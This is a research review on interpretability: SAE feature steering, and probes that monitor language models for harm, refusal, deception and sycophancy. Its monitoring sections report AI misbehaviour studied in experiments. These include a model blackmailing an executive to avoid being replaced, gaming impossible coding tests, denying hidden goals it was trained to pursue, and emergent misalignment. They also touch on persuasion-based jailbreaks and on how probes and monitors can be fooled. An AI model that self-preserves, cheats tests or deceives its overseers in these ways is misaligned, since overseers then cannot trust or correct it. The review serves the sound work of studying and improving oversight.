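One response to incomplete names is to give a feature several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups the texts that strongly activate a feature and describes each group separately. This is better than one vague description for a feature that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers. But separate descriptions of the "6 + 9" feature, such as "astronomical tables" and "journal citations", could make one meaning look like several. The descriptions are based on what activates the feature, so they would not have revealed the "we" style.

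### Predicting side effects

Measuring a feature's effects in many texts takes a lot of computation, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would steer cleanly. Duan measured 300 features in each of four language models by adding each feature's direction to the activation in a range of texts, including some that did not normally activate the feature.

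Duan measured two properties. Stability is the average similarity between the effect in one text and the feature's average effect. Collateral is the number of later SAE features that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the token scores. If $u_j$ is the strength of a later feature, adding $\alpha d_f$ to the activation $h$ changes it by approximately

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla_h u_j \cdot d_f$$

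A direction that overlaps with what many later features respond to will disturb many of those features. It might therefore be possible to predict a feature's side effects from its direction, from which other features are active at the same time, and from how strongly its direction would affect the token scores if there were no later layers.

Predictions from such statistics had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with one version of stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features affected (collateral). They were least accurate for Gemma-2-2B. The best single predictor varied by model. In GPT-2-small, it was how close other features' directions were to the feature's own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor of collateral was the feature's direct effect on the token scores, and the best predictor of stability was the length of the feature's direction.

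Duan then selected new features that the method predicted to be clean or messy and steered with them in new texts:

| Model | Stability: clean vs messy | Collateral: clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 vs 0.21* | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 vs 0.21* | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

*Difference not statistically significant.

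In both models, the method limited collateral damage to other features but did not find features whose effects were more stable across texts. It reduced collateral by about a quarter in Llama. Even the features it predicted to be clean had a stability of only 0.22 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma. The groups contained only 25 to 32 features, so the smaller differences may not hold in a larger test.

### Would a finer dictionary help?

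If a feature mixes several meanings, a larger dictionary might give each one its own entry. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an SAE can recover the original single-meaning features from a layer that stores several of them in the same dimensions. Let $f$ be the true strengths and $W$ the matrix whose columns are the features' directions, so that the layer's activation is $x = Wf$. For the arrangements of directions they consider, one optimal SAE computes

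$$z = \sigma(W^{\top} W f)$$

In the first example, feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the strengths of features 2 and 3 partly cancel.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Strength found by the SAE | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The SAE ranks feature 1 first, although feature 2 is twice as strong, and misses feature 3. The reconstruction error does not reveal these mistakes, because the strengths the SAE finds reconstruct the activation perfectly. A wider dictionary might not help, because leaving the extra entries unused is also an optimal solution.

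Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact when the features are so rare that two almost never occur together. The example suggests the errors grow gradually outside this limit, because feature 2 is distorted only when feature 3 is also present. The proof assumes independent features and a simplified SAE. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in training to the dimensions that mix the most features. This made the learned features more interpretable in their experiments.

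Features that often occur together create a different problem. Earlier, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* showed that SAEs tend to merge them. The same work calculates what it costs to prevent this. Let $R$ be the average number of active features and $D$ the average squared reconstruction error. If every feature has a single meaning, and the concepts have equal strength and directions at right angles, then

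$$D + R = \text{average number of concepts present in an input}$$

Suppose every input contains concepts A, B and C, but the SAE may use only two features at a time. If each feature represents a single concept, one concept is left out, giving an error of 3 − 2 = 1. The SAE can avoid this error by using one feature for "A and B" and another for C. Adding more single-concept features to the dictionary would not remove the error, because the limit is on how many features can be active at once. Representing the three concepts separately without error requires three active features.

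It is also hard to tell whether a new dictionary is an improvement. In the study, none of the common measures of polysemanticity tested on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2 clearly behaved as the theory requires. Scores based on descriptions written by a language model did worse than much simpler measures.

Even a perfect dictionary would not solve the problem of multiple effects. It might contain a feature that responds only to "6 + 9", but that feature would still support 95 in one text and 1995 in another. A finer dictionary could split the feature into "6 + 9 in citations" and "6 + 9 in tables", but the citation feature would support 1985 for volume 26 of *Polymer* and 1995 for volume 36. The split would also hide that the model uses the same calculation in both kinds of text.

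Duan's results also give no reason to expect larger feature dictionaries to eliminate side effects. When Llama's dictionary of about 32,000 features was replaced with one of about 128,000, side effects remained predictable, though somewhat less so. The comparison did not establish whether steering with the finer features was cleaner overall.

Polysemanticity and multiple use therefore need different solutions. Researchers can address polysemanticity by changing the dictionary or separating the routes that activate the feature. If a feature has one meaning but several effects, the explanation has to state which effect it has in the given text. For example, removing the "6 + 9" feature and listing the tokens whose scores change would show that the feature supported 1995 in the *Polymer* citation.

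Hoang and colleagues suggest that steering an operation such as copying may require an intervention that adapts to the prompt and to the word the model is copying. A fixed direction that favours "apple" cannot control copying in general, because the next prompt may require the model to copy "car".

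## Concepts used to monitor a model

A feature with several effects is a nuisance for someone steering a model. For someone supervising one, it casts doubt on what an alarm means. Overseers can use a probe for a concept such as harm or deception as an alarm, and inspect or stop the model when the reading is high. The argument that sharing makes this harder has four steps:

1. The monitor reads a concept, not the behaviour that worries the overseer.
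2. The model uses the same concept when it behaves well.
3. An alarm therefore does not show which behaviour is occurring.
4. Suppressing the concept would damage the good behaviour as well as the bad.

Step 1 is true of almost any probe, because a probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples. Step 2 has to be checked for each concept. Step 4 needs separate evidence, because a probe can read a direction that the model hardly uses, as in the motion and colour networks. Removing a feature can also have different effects in different texts, as Hoang and colleagues found with FEGA.

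### Harm and refusal

Researchers have often used one direction to represent both harm and refusal. If the model also used one direction for both, a high reading on that direction would always accompany a refusal, so a monitor could never detect the model helping with something it had represented as harmful.

Harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart in a model's activations because models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the instruction. The exceptions clustered with other requests by harmfulness at the end of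 the instruction, and by whether the model refused them at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions were roughly 84 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.1).

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test could not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". Their examples show the typical results:

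| Request | No steering | Steering with harm | Steering with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (harm added) | No (refusal added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (harm subtracted) | No (refusal added) |

Adding the refusal direction pushed the answers towards "No", whereas a direction that represented harm should have pushed them towards "Certainly". But models also use "No" to refuse, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal direction may simply trigger such words. The test therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same.

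With two separate readings, a monitor can distinguish cases that one reading would confuse:

| | Refusal low | Refusal high |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm low** | Ordinary answer | Needless refusal |
| **Harm high** | Possible help with something harmful | Justified refusal |

The harm reading alone is also useful for detecting harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested it on requests that used persuasion to get past a model's refusals. On the model Qwen2, the detector classified 75% of these requests correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

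### Where the separation is less clear

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extended this work to four open models. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the cosine between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at a later point was 0.16. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, it was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the higher value to overlapping examples, because the two directions have to be almost the same if nearly all the harmful requests in a sample are also the refused ones. In the reasoning that the model writes before answering, the cosine was 0.49. How separate the concepts look therefore depends on where researchers read them and which examples they use.

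Low cosines are also limited evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. A low cosine between the harm and refusal directions shows that one reading does not duplicate the other, but the harm concept can still cause refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on by pairing similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request to the other changed both the model's refusal signal and its moral judgement signal. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only part of the activation, either a subspace that represents moral content or the harm direction alone, and measured what share of the full effect remained.

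| Model | Moral subspace: judgement | Moral subspace: refusal | Harm direction: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

In OLMo, refusal depended much less than judgement on moral content, although even with 42 pairs of requests the confidence interval for the difference included zero. In Llama, both depended on it heavily. Qwen fell in between, but 19 pairs were too few to tell which of the two it resembles more. The harm direction reproduced only a third of OLMo's refusal effect, so much of what drives refusal in OLMo remains unidentified.

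These differences matter for step 4. Removing OLMo's refusal direction lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero, and its accuracy on moral judgements was 75% before and 73% after. In Llama, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%. Removing random directions left it at 74.7%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. Suppressing a concept can therefore reduce accuracy much more in one model than in another of about the same size.

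Experiments on GPT-OSS also show why a harm reading taken from the prompt cannot predict the response. Reblitz-Richardson inserted the beginning of an analysis into the model's reasoning. The model refused all seven harmless requests when the inserted analysis found fault with them, and it complied with six of ten harmful requests when the analysis excused them.

The causal role of the harm direction is uncertain too. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the "Certainly" or "No" test, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. It initially reversed 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but none in a stricter test that also steered with random directions of equal length. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal did not exceed 0.10 in any layer. The effect of adding the harm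 direction in a middle layer faded before the output. The model detected harm similarly across languages but refused unevenly, so the harm reading would have been a poor guide to whether it refused.

Harm may itself be several concepts. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* found that subcategories of harm in Olmo 3 7B do not converge on one direction, although they occupy a shared space. A probe for harm in general can cover many of these categories without identifying which one is present.

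Keeping the harm and refusal directions separate can be less safe than coupling them, because a model may then recognise harm without refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. Coupling would make the two readings rise and fall together, so an overseer would learn less from comparing them. But it should also make the most worrying combination, high harm with low refusal, less common.

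### Lies, jokes and rehearsed lines

The case for step 2 is stronger for deception. Language models produce false statements for many innocent reasons, such as writing fiction or playing a game. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, tests whether existing deception probes can recognise these situations as honest.

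Gupta and colleagues used two probes that other researchers had trained on Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on facts that the model was about to complete under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on new conversations in which the model was not trying to fool anyone, so every alarm was a false positive. In one conversation, for example, an actor rehearses a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

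| Honest situation | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, reciting a lie as an actor | 87–100% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the other |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false information or the topic of deception rather than to an intention to deceive. The lower rates for translation and paraphrase suggest that repeating a lie is not enough to trigger an alarm. The two probes also gave completely different results for the peasant, so the name "deception" covers different concepts depending on the training data. The results apply only to these probes and this model.

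Better training data can remove some of this ambiguity. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. They narrowed the target from deception to knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false. Most of the transcripts add a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on whether the reply is true:

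| Earlier answer | Reply to the question | Label for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

Neither an earlier false answer nor the word "Yes" alone determines the label, so a probe has to use the relation between them. When testing a probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues often ran the model once with each reply and subtracted one score from the other. This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as a dramatic topic.

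The probes were tested on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After each action, the model was asked whether it had done something the user had not requested, and the probe read its activations while it answered. In two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions.

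A further experiment used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two models can give the same denial although only one is lying, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell which one is. In one such comparison, a probe detected 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. Across eight models with hidden goals, AUROCs were above 90% for five, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last.

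The probes' results also depended on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free user. A reading that is correct in one context can still mislead an overseer who wants to know whether the model ever has the goal.

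These results weaken the claim that deception probes can't distinguish lies from surface features, but they don't address the objection about jokes and acting, because the tests with agents contained neither. A deliberate wrong answer in a game might even count as a knowing falsehood, since the definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. The probe would then detect the concept correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat the detection as a sign of danger.

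False alarms also accumulate over a run. If a probe flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, 63% of harmless 100-step runs will contain at least one alarm. In the long BashArena runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced false positives by asking specifically about a "hidden side task", but an overseer has to know roughly what to look for to ask such a question.

### Agreement that is not sycophancy

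Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, poses a similar problem because agreement is usually harmless. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that separates sycophantic from genuine agreement. In each prompt, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and asks for the model's view. The model's agreement counts as sycophantic only if the belief is false.

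In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used these data to train probes on Llama-3.1-8B. In their training set, 29% of the non-sycophantic examples are genuine agreements. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would wrongly flag all of these. On a test set with the same mix, it would still score an AUROC of 0.855, because it would rank the other 71% below the sycophantic examples and tie on the 29%. Overseers therefore need the false positive rate on genuine agreement as well as the overall score.

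Bajwa and Poesio also compared directions for detecting a behaviour with directions for steering it. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, one fitting method gave the best detectors and another gave the best steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection. Suppressing the direction that an accurate probe uses may therefore have little effect on the behaviour.

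### One reading for many behaviours

Sharing a concept between labels could be an advantage as well as a weakness, because nobody can list every way a model might misbehave. If many kinds of misbehaviour depend on one concept, a single probe for that concept could detect them all, including some that the overseer has not anticipated.

Evidence for such a concept comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other contexts. For instance, a model trained on insecure code may recommend enslaving humans. In 2025, Wang and colleagues identified a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o for a "toxic persona", a kind of character the model can imitate, and showed that steering this feature could control the effect.

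In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. They trained one version of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice from the same field. They compared the average activations of SAE features in the two versions on 44 prompts, and chose about 30 candidate features per model for steering. To measure misalignment, they collected 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions and had a language model grade them.

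Training on harmful advice produced misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of cases. Steering a single feature in an otherwise normal Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62%. That feature normally responds to requests to make the model "uncensored" or "evil". In all four models, similar kinds of features became more active, including those for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, while features for refusal and assistant identity became less active.

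The 62% result is exceptional. Only a fifth of the candidates induced misalignment at all, despite their suspicious names. In the three other models, the candidates' best rates averaged between 2% and 5%, compared with at most 0.2% for random features.

The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misalignment, including fantasies of being worshipped and strict rules about how men and women should behave. Subtracting the first of these reduced misalignment to about 1% after training in any of the three fields. But subtracting the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reverse it. An overseer would therefore have to monitor several persona features.

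These experiments show that the features can cause misalignment, but they don't measure how often the features would raise false alarms in ordinary use. A feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant might be just as active when the model declines the request as when it complies. Sarcasm features would have the same problem as the deception probes.

### Desperation

Emotion concepts are even more general. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 of them in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. To get one direction per emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns also common in neutral text.

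The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In otherwise identical messages from a user who reported taking a painkiller, a larger, more dangerous dose raised the "afraid" reading and lowered the "calm" one.

The "desperate" direction influenced two very different kinds of misbehaviour. In the first test, the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Anthropic reports that an early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* gives the rates as 72% with "desperate" added and zero with "calm" added.

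In the second test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, so it could pass only by exploiting weaknesses in the tests. The "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. Steering had the same effects as in the first test, with "desperate" increasing cheating and "calm" reducing it. Sometimes the cheating model's written reasoning remained composed, so an overseer could have seen a warning sign in the reading that was missing from the text. Anthropic suggests that emotion concepts could be more useful for monitoring than a list of specific bad behaviours, because the same concept can apply to different behaviours.

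The same generality makes an alarm based on one concept ambiguous, because the concept can be active in different situations. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" direction first became more active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It also became more active when the model was running out of tokens during a coding session. The "angry" direction is even more ambiguous, since it was active while the model recognised that a request to exploit vulnerable young users was harmful, yet moderate steering with it made blackmail more likely.

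Reading the concept at the right point can help resolve the ambiguity. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings at the end of the user's message and just before the model's reply. The later readings had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotions in the reply, compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones. However, messages from people in distress, such as a user facing eviction, also produced matching emotion readings just before the reply, so the position of a reading is not enough to distinguish a desperate user from a model about to act desperately.

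Suppressing emotions would also have side effects. Steering with "blissful" or "hostile" while the model read a task description changed how strongly it preferred that task. Reducing "nervous" made blackmail more likely, even though a high reading for nervousness might look like a warning sign.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a test in which Gemma 3 12B chose blackmail about two-thirds of the time. The decision was visible in the activations, but steering along the corresponding direction had little effect, whereas steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction could raise or lower the blackmail rate. In *Gemotions*, an informal replication on a Gemma 4 model, the rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" and 82% with "calm". Both changes were as expected but small, and the high starting rate left little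 room for an increase.

### When a shared concept is a good alarm

An alarm and a diagnosis require different comparisons. For any two explanations $A$ and $B$ of a high reading,

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{alarm})}{P(B\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid A)}{P(\text{alarm}\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the factor by which the alarm changes the odds. For a good alarm, it must be large when $A$ is dangerous and $B$ is harmless. For a diagnosis, it must also differ clearly from 1 when $A$ and $B$ are two dangerous behaviours. A shared concept can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

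Take an invented service with 100,000 conversations and a "desperate" probe:

| What happens | Conversations | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cheats on a task | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| The model attempts blackmail | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| A desperate user gets a harmless reply | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| Ordinary conversation | 97,900 | 1% | 979 |

The probe flags 2,869 of 100,000 conversations and catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. This is useful if a person or a monitor that uses more compute can check the flagged conversations. But only 3% of those are dangerous, and among that 3% the ratio of cheating to blackmail is 60 to 40, the same as among all the dangerous conversations. Separate probes for cheating and blackmail could distinguish the two, but they might miss a third behaviour they weren't trained on.

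A shared concept is therefore a good alarm when most of the dangerous behaviours activate it, few harmless ones do, and someone can examine what it flags. To identify the behaviour, the overseer needs a second reading that differs between the possible causes, as refusal does for requests that the model recognises as harmful. Training methods that keep concepts separate may make such readings easier to obtain. Automatic suppression is risky without a second reading. If the service subtracted "desperate" after every alarm, 63% of the conversations it altered would be harmless replies to people in distress.

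## Choosing tasks and penalties that separate concepts

Whether a model gives separate readings for concepts such as harm and refusal depends partly on what its developers train it to predict. Under some conditions, adding tasks makes concepts easier to separate, even though more concepts then share the same layers.

A network trained on one task can discard everything about an input except the answer. If it is trained on many tasks that depend on different mixtures of the same few factors (properties that vary from input to input, such as the size of a fruit), it has to represent the factors themselves.

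### Three buyers and two factors

In this invented example, a network predicts from several blurry photographs of a fruit which of three buyers would accept it. Ripeness and size each average 0, and a buyer accepts the fruit if a weighted sum of the two is above 0. On a chart of ripeness against size, each buyer's rule is a straight line with the accepted fruit on one side. No label gives the fruit's ripeness or size.

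The photographs suggest a ripeness of 0.10 and a size of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.10 for each:

| Buyer | Weight of ripeness | Weight of size | Distance from the line | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

A fruit one standard error from the line has an 84% chance of being on the accepted side, so a network that outputs the right probabilities also reveals the distances. Adding the distances for B and C gives 1.6 × ripeness = 0.16, so the ripeness is 0.10. Subtracting them gives 1.2 × size = 0.06, so the size is 0.05. Buyer A's distance agrees with both values. A least-squares fit to all three distances gives

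$$\text{ripeness} = 0.22\,d_A + 0.40\,d_B + 0.69\,d_C \qquad \text{size} = 0.51\,d_A + 0.30\,d_B - 0.68\,d_C$$

With sigmoid outputs, the score behind each probability in the table is 16 to 17 times the distance. If the head is linear, each score is also a weighted sum of the activations in the last shared layer. Ripeness and size are then very nearly weighted sums of those activations too, so each has its own direction in the layer even though neither has its own label.

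### The general result

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a general version. An input has $D$ factors, $x$. The network receives $t$ observations of them, each with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A further function may scramble the observations in any way that never makes two different ones identical. Task $i$ is true when $c_i \cdot x > b_i$. If $C$ is the matrix whose rows are the $c_i$, $p$ the list of correct probabilities and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the best estimate of the factors is

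$$\mu = (C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(p) + b\right)$$

For the fruit, $\sigma/\sqrt t$ was 0.10 and every $b_i$ was 0. A network that outputs $p$ must contain this estimate, and with sigmoid-like outputs a linear probe can read it almost exactly. The proof depends on four conditions:

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Each task is a straight cut through the factors | A strongly curved boundary no longer gives one weighted sum of the factors, though a gentle curve does little harm |
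| There are at least as many tasks as factors, and the cuts point in enough different directions | If all the buyers used the same weights, only one mixture of ripeness and size would be recoverable |
| The observations are noisy | The correct probabilities are all 0 or 1, so they reveal the side of each line but not the distance |
| The network outputs the correct probabilities | Its errors carry over to the factors, although independent errors shrink as the number of tasks grows |

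Longer observation makes the estimate more accurate, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt t$.

The theorem does not guarantee right angles when there are only a few tasks. In the space of the three buyers' scores, the directions used to read ripeness and size are about 109 degrees apart. With many randomly chosen tasks, the angle approaches 90 degrees.

### What happened in trained networks

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on networks that received 20 noisy observations of two factors. They trained a linear probe on three quarters of the possible combinations of factor values, then tested it on the remaining quarter. The probe explained 96% of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97% when it was trained on all four. Because of the noise, even a perfect estimate would explain only 97.6%. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, did well with as few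 tasks as factors. Simpler recurrent networks, which read the observations one at a time, needed more tasks before the directions came close to right angles.

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) had already reported the same pattern in networks without this kind of noise. The networks' inputs mixed five factors together in a code of nearly 200 dimensions. After training on one task, the last shared layer varied mostly along the single direction that gave the answer. With more tasks, the factors reappeared. Johnston and Fusi tested this by training probes on half of the factor space and applying them to the other half. Accuracy on a new yes-or-no question passed 90% with eight tasks, and the probes explained over 80% of the variance in a factor's exact value with nine.

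Johnston and Fusi explain the result by the number of dimensions in the required outputs. If $P$ tasks are straight cuts through $D$ factors, their answers vary in roughly $\min(P, D)$ dimensions, and training strengthens about that many directions in the layer. When they instead divided the factor space into a grid and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random, the answers to one task did little to predict the answers to another, and the network did not recover the factors. Yet 15 straight cuts were enough to keep the factors readable even when the network also had to learn 45 grid tasks.

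Examples don't need a label for every task. When each example was labeled for only one task but the network still had to answer them all, the number of tasks needed to reach the two thresholds rose to 11 and 14. But telling the network which task to perform can prevent the separation. Vafidis and colleagues trained a network on two tasks, one that depended on the sum of two factors and one that depended on their difference, and named the task at the start of each trial. The network used a different region of its activation space for each task and kept only the sum or the difference, so neither factor could be read on its own.

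It is unclear which case a language model resembles. A prompt usually specifies the task, as the signal did. But Vafidis and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word in varied text amounts to many tasks that share an underlying meaning. Their experiments do not settle this, and they acknowledge that some problems may have no factors worth separating.

### Separate directions, mixed units

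These results concern directions rather than individual units, so they are compatible with the pressures that make units serve several labels. In the recurrent networks and transformers of Vafidis and colleagues, individual units responded to both factors. The theorem also assumes a layer large enough to hold all the factors, so it does not rule out superposition when there are more concepts than dimensions.

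Tests that look for one unit per factor can therefore miss the separation. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, trained image networks on ten artificial tasks, each a random nonlinear function of factors such as an object's shape and colour. One of their measures, completeness, is 1 if a single activation in the shared layer predicts each factor, and 0 if all the activations matter equally:

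| Training | Simple 2D shapes | 3D scenes | Robot arm images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Ten tasks, one joint head | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ten tasks, separate heads | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The extra tasks and separate heads both helped, but the scores remained low. FactorVAE, a method designed to give each factor its own activation, scored 0.41, 0.33 and 0.09 on the same images. The multitask scores would likely be low if training separates directions without aligning them with units. Maziarka and colleagues measured only units, so the scores don't show how well the directions were separated.

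A stricter architecture can force the alignment. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) divide the last shared layer into groups of units. In each group, the most active unit outputs 1 and all the others output 0. They prove that each unit stands for exactly one value of one factor, such as "red" or "square", if the groups match the factors in number and size, all combinations of the factors' values occur, and the network solves enough different linear tasks perfectly.

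The proof applies only when the groups match the factors, but Gutheil and colleagues report similar representations, with one or more units for each value, in experiments where the groups did not match. But training is less reliable because a winner-take-all step has no useful gradient and researchers have to approximate one. On a problem with 30 tasks and five factors of five values each, three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly.

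Tasks can still depend on the same concept after the concepts are separated from each other. All three fruit buyers care about ripeness, so removing the ripeness direction would change the predictions for all three.

### When harmful requests are always refused

Suppose a chatbot's training data contain 5,000 harmful requests, each with a refusal, and 5,000 harmless requests, each with a helpful answer. Its developers train it to predict two labels, "harmful" and "refuse", which split the data in the same way. Adding the labels "dangerous" and "decline politely" would not help separate the concepts if they also split the data that way.

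Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, offer a way to describe the problem. For a set of tasks $\mathcal{H}$, two inputs belong to the same group if every task gives them the same answer:

$$x \sim x' \iff h(x) = h(x') \text{ for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

To perform the tasks, a network only needs to distinguish between these groups. Adding a task can split a group but never merge two. The chatbot's data form only two groups, so one direction is enough for both labels. Every error in one label then pushes that direction the same way as the corresponding error in the other.

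Cases of harm without refusal, and of refusal without harm, would create four groups. The developers don't have to teach the chatbot to assist with attacks to get them:

| | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | A user asks for help building a bomb | A moderator asks whether a message about building a bomb breaks the rules |
| **Harmless content** | A customer asks a shop's chatbot to write a school essay, which is outside its job | A user asks for help baking a cake |

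The moderator's question contains harmful content but is not itself a harmful request, so the data still lacks the case that worries an overseer most, in which the model recognises a harmful request and helps anyway. A monitor would have to extrapolate to that case from the others.

An experiment by Vafidis and colleagues suggests that going from no exceptions to a few matters more than balancing the data exactly. They trained networks on two strongly correlated factors, then tested them on all combinations. The factors remained easy to read up to a correlation of 0.97, but performance dropped sharply when the correlation reached 1. For two yes-or-no labels that are each true half of the time, a correlation of 0.97 means that they differ in 1.5% of examples, or 150 of the chatbot's 10,000. This figure is only an illustration, because the experiment used continuous factors and 24 tasks that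 mixed them in different proportions.

A network must distinguish at least the groups in its training data, but it may distinguish more. A language model is trained on a great deal of text before its developers teach it to refuse, and in that text people often discuss harmful things without refusing anything. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found nearly perpendicular harm and refusal directions in Llama 2. But training on data with only two groups does not require the model to keep harm and refusal separate.

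Good performance on the original task would not reveal such a loss. Meng and colleagues compared nine pairs of image networks whose scores on their original task differed by 0.004 on average. They trained one network in each pair with an extra target, which required a temporary head to recover the distinctions they expected later tasks to need. After they replaced the original heads with new ones trained on a few examples, the networks with the extra target scored 0.17 higher on new tasks.

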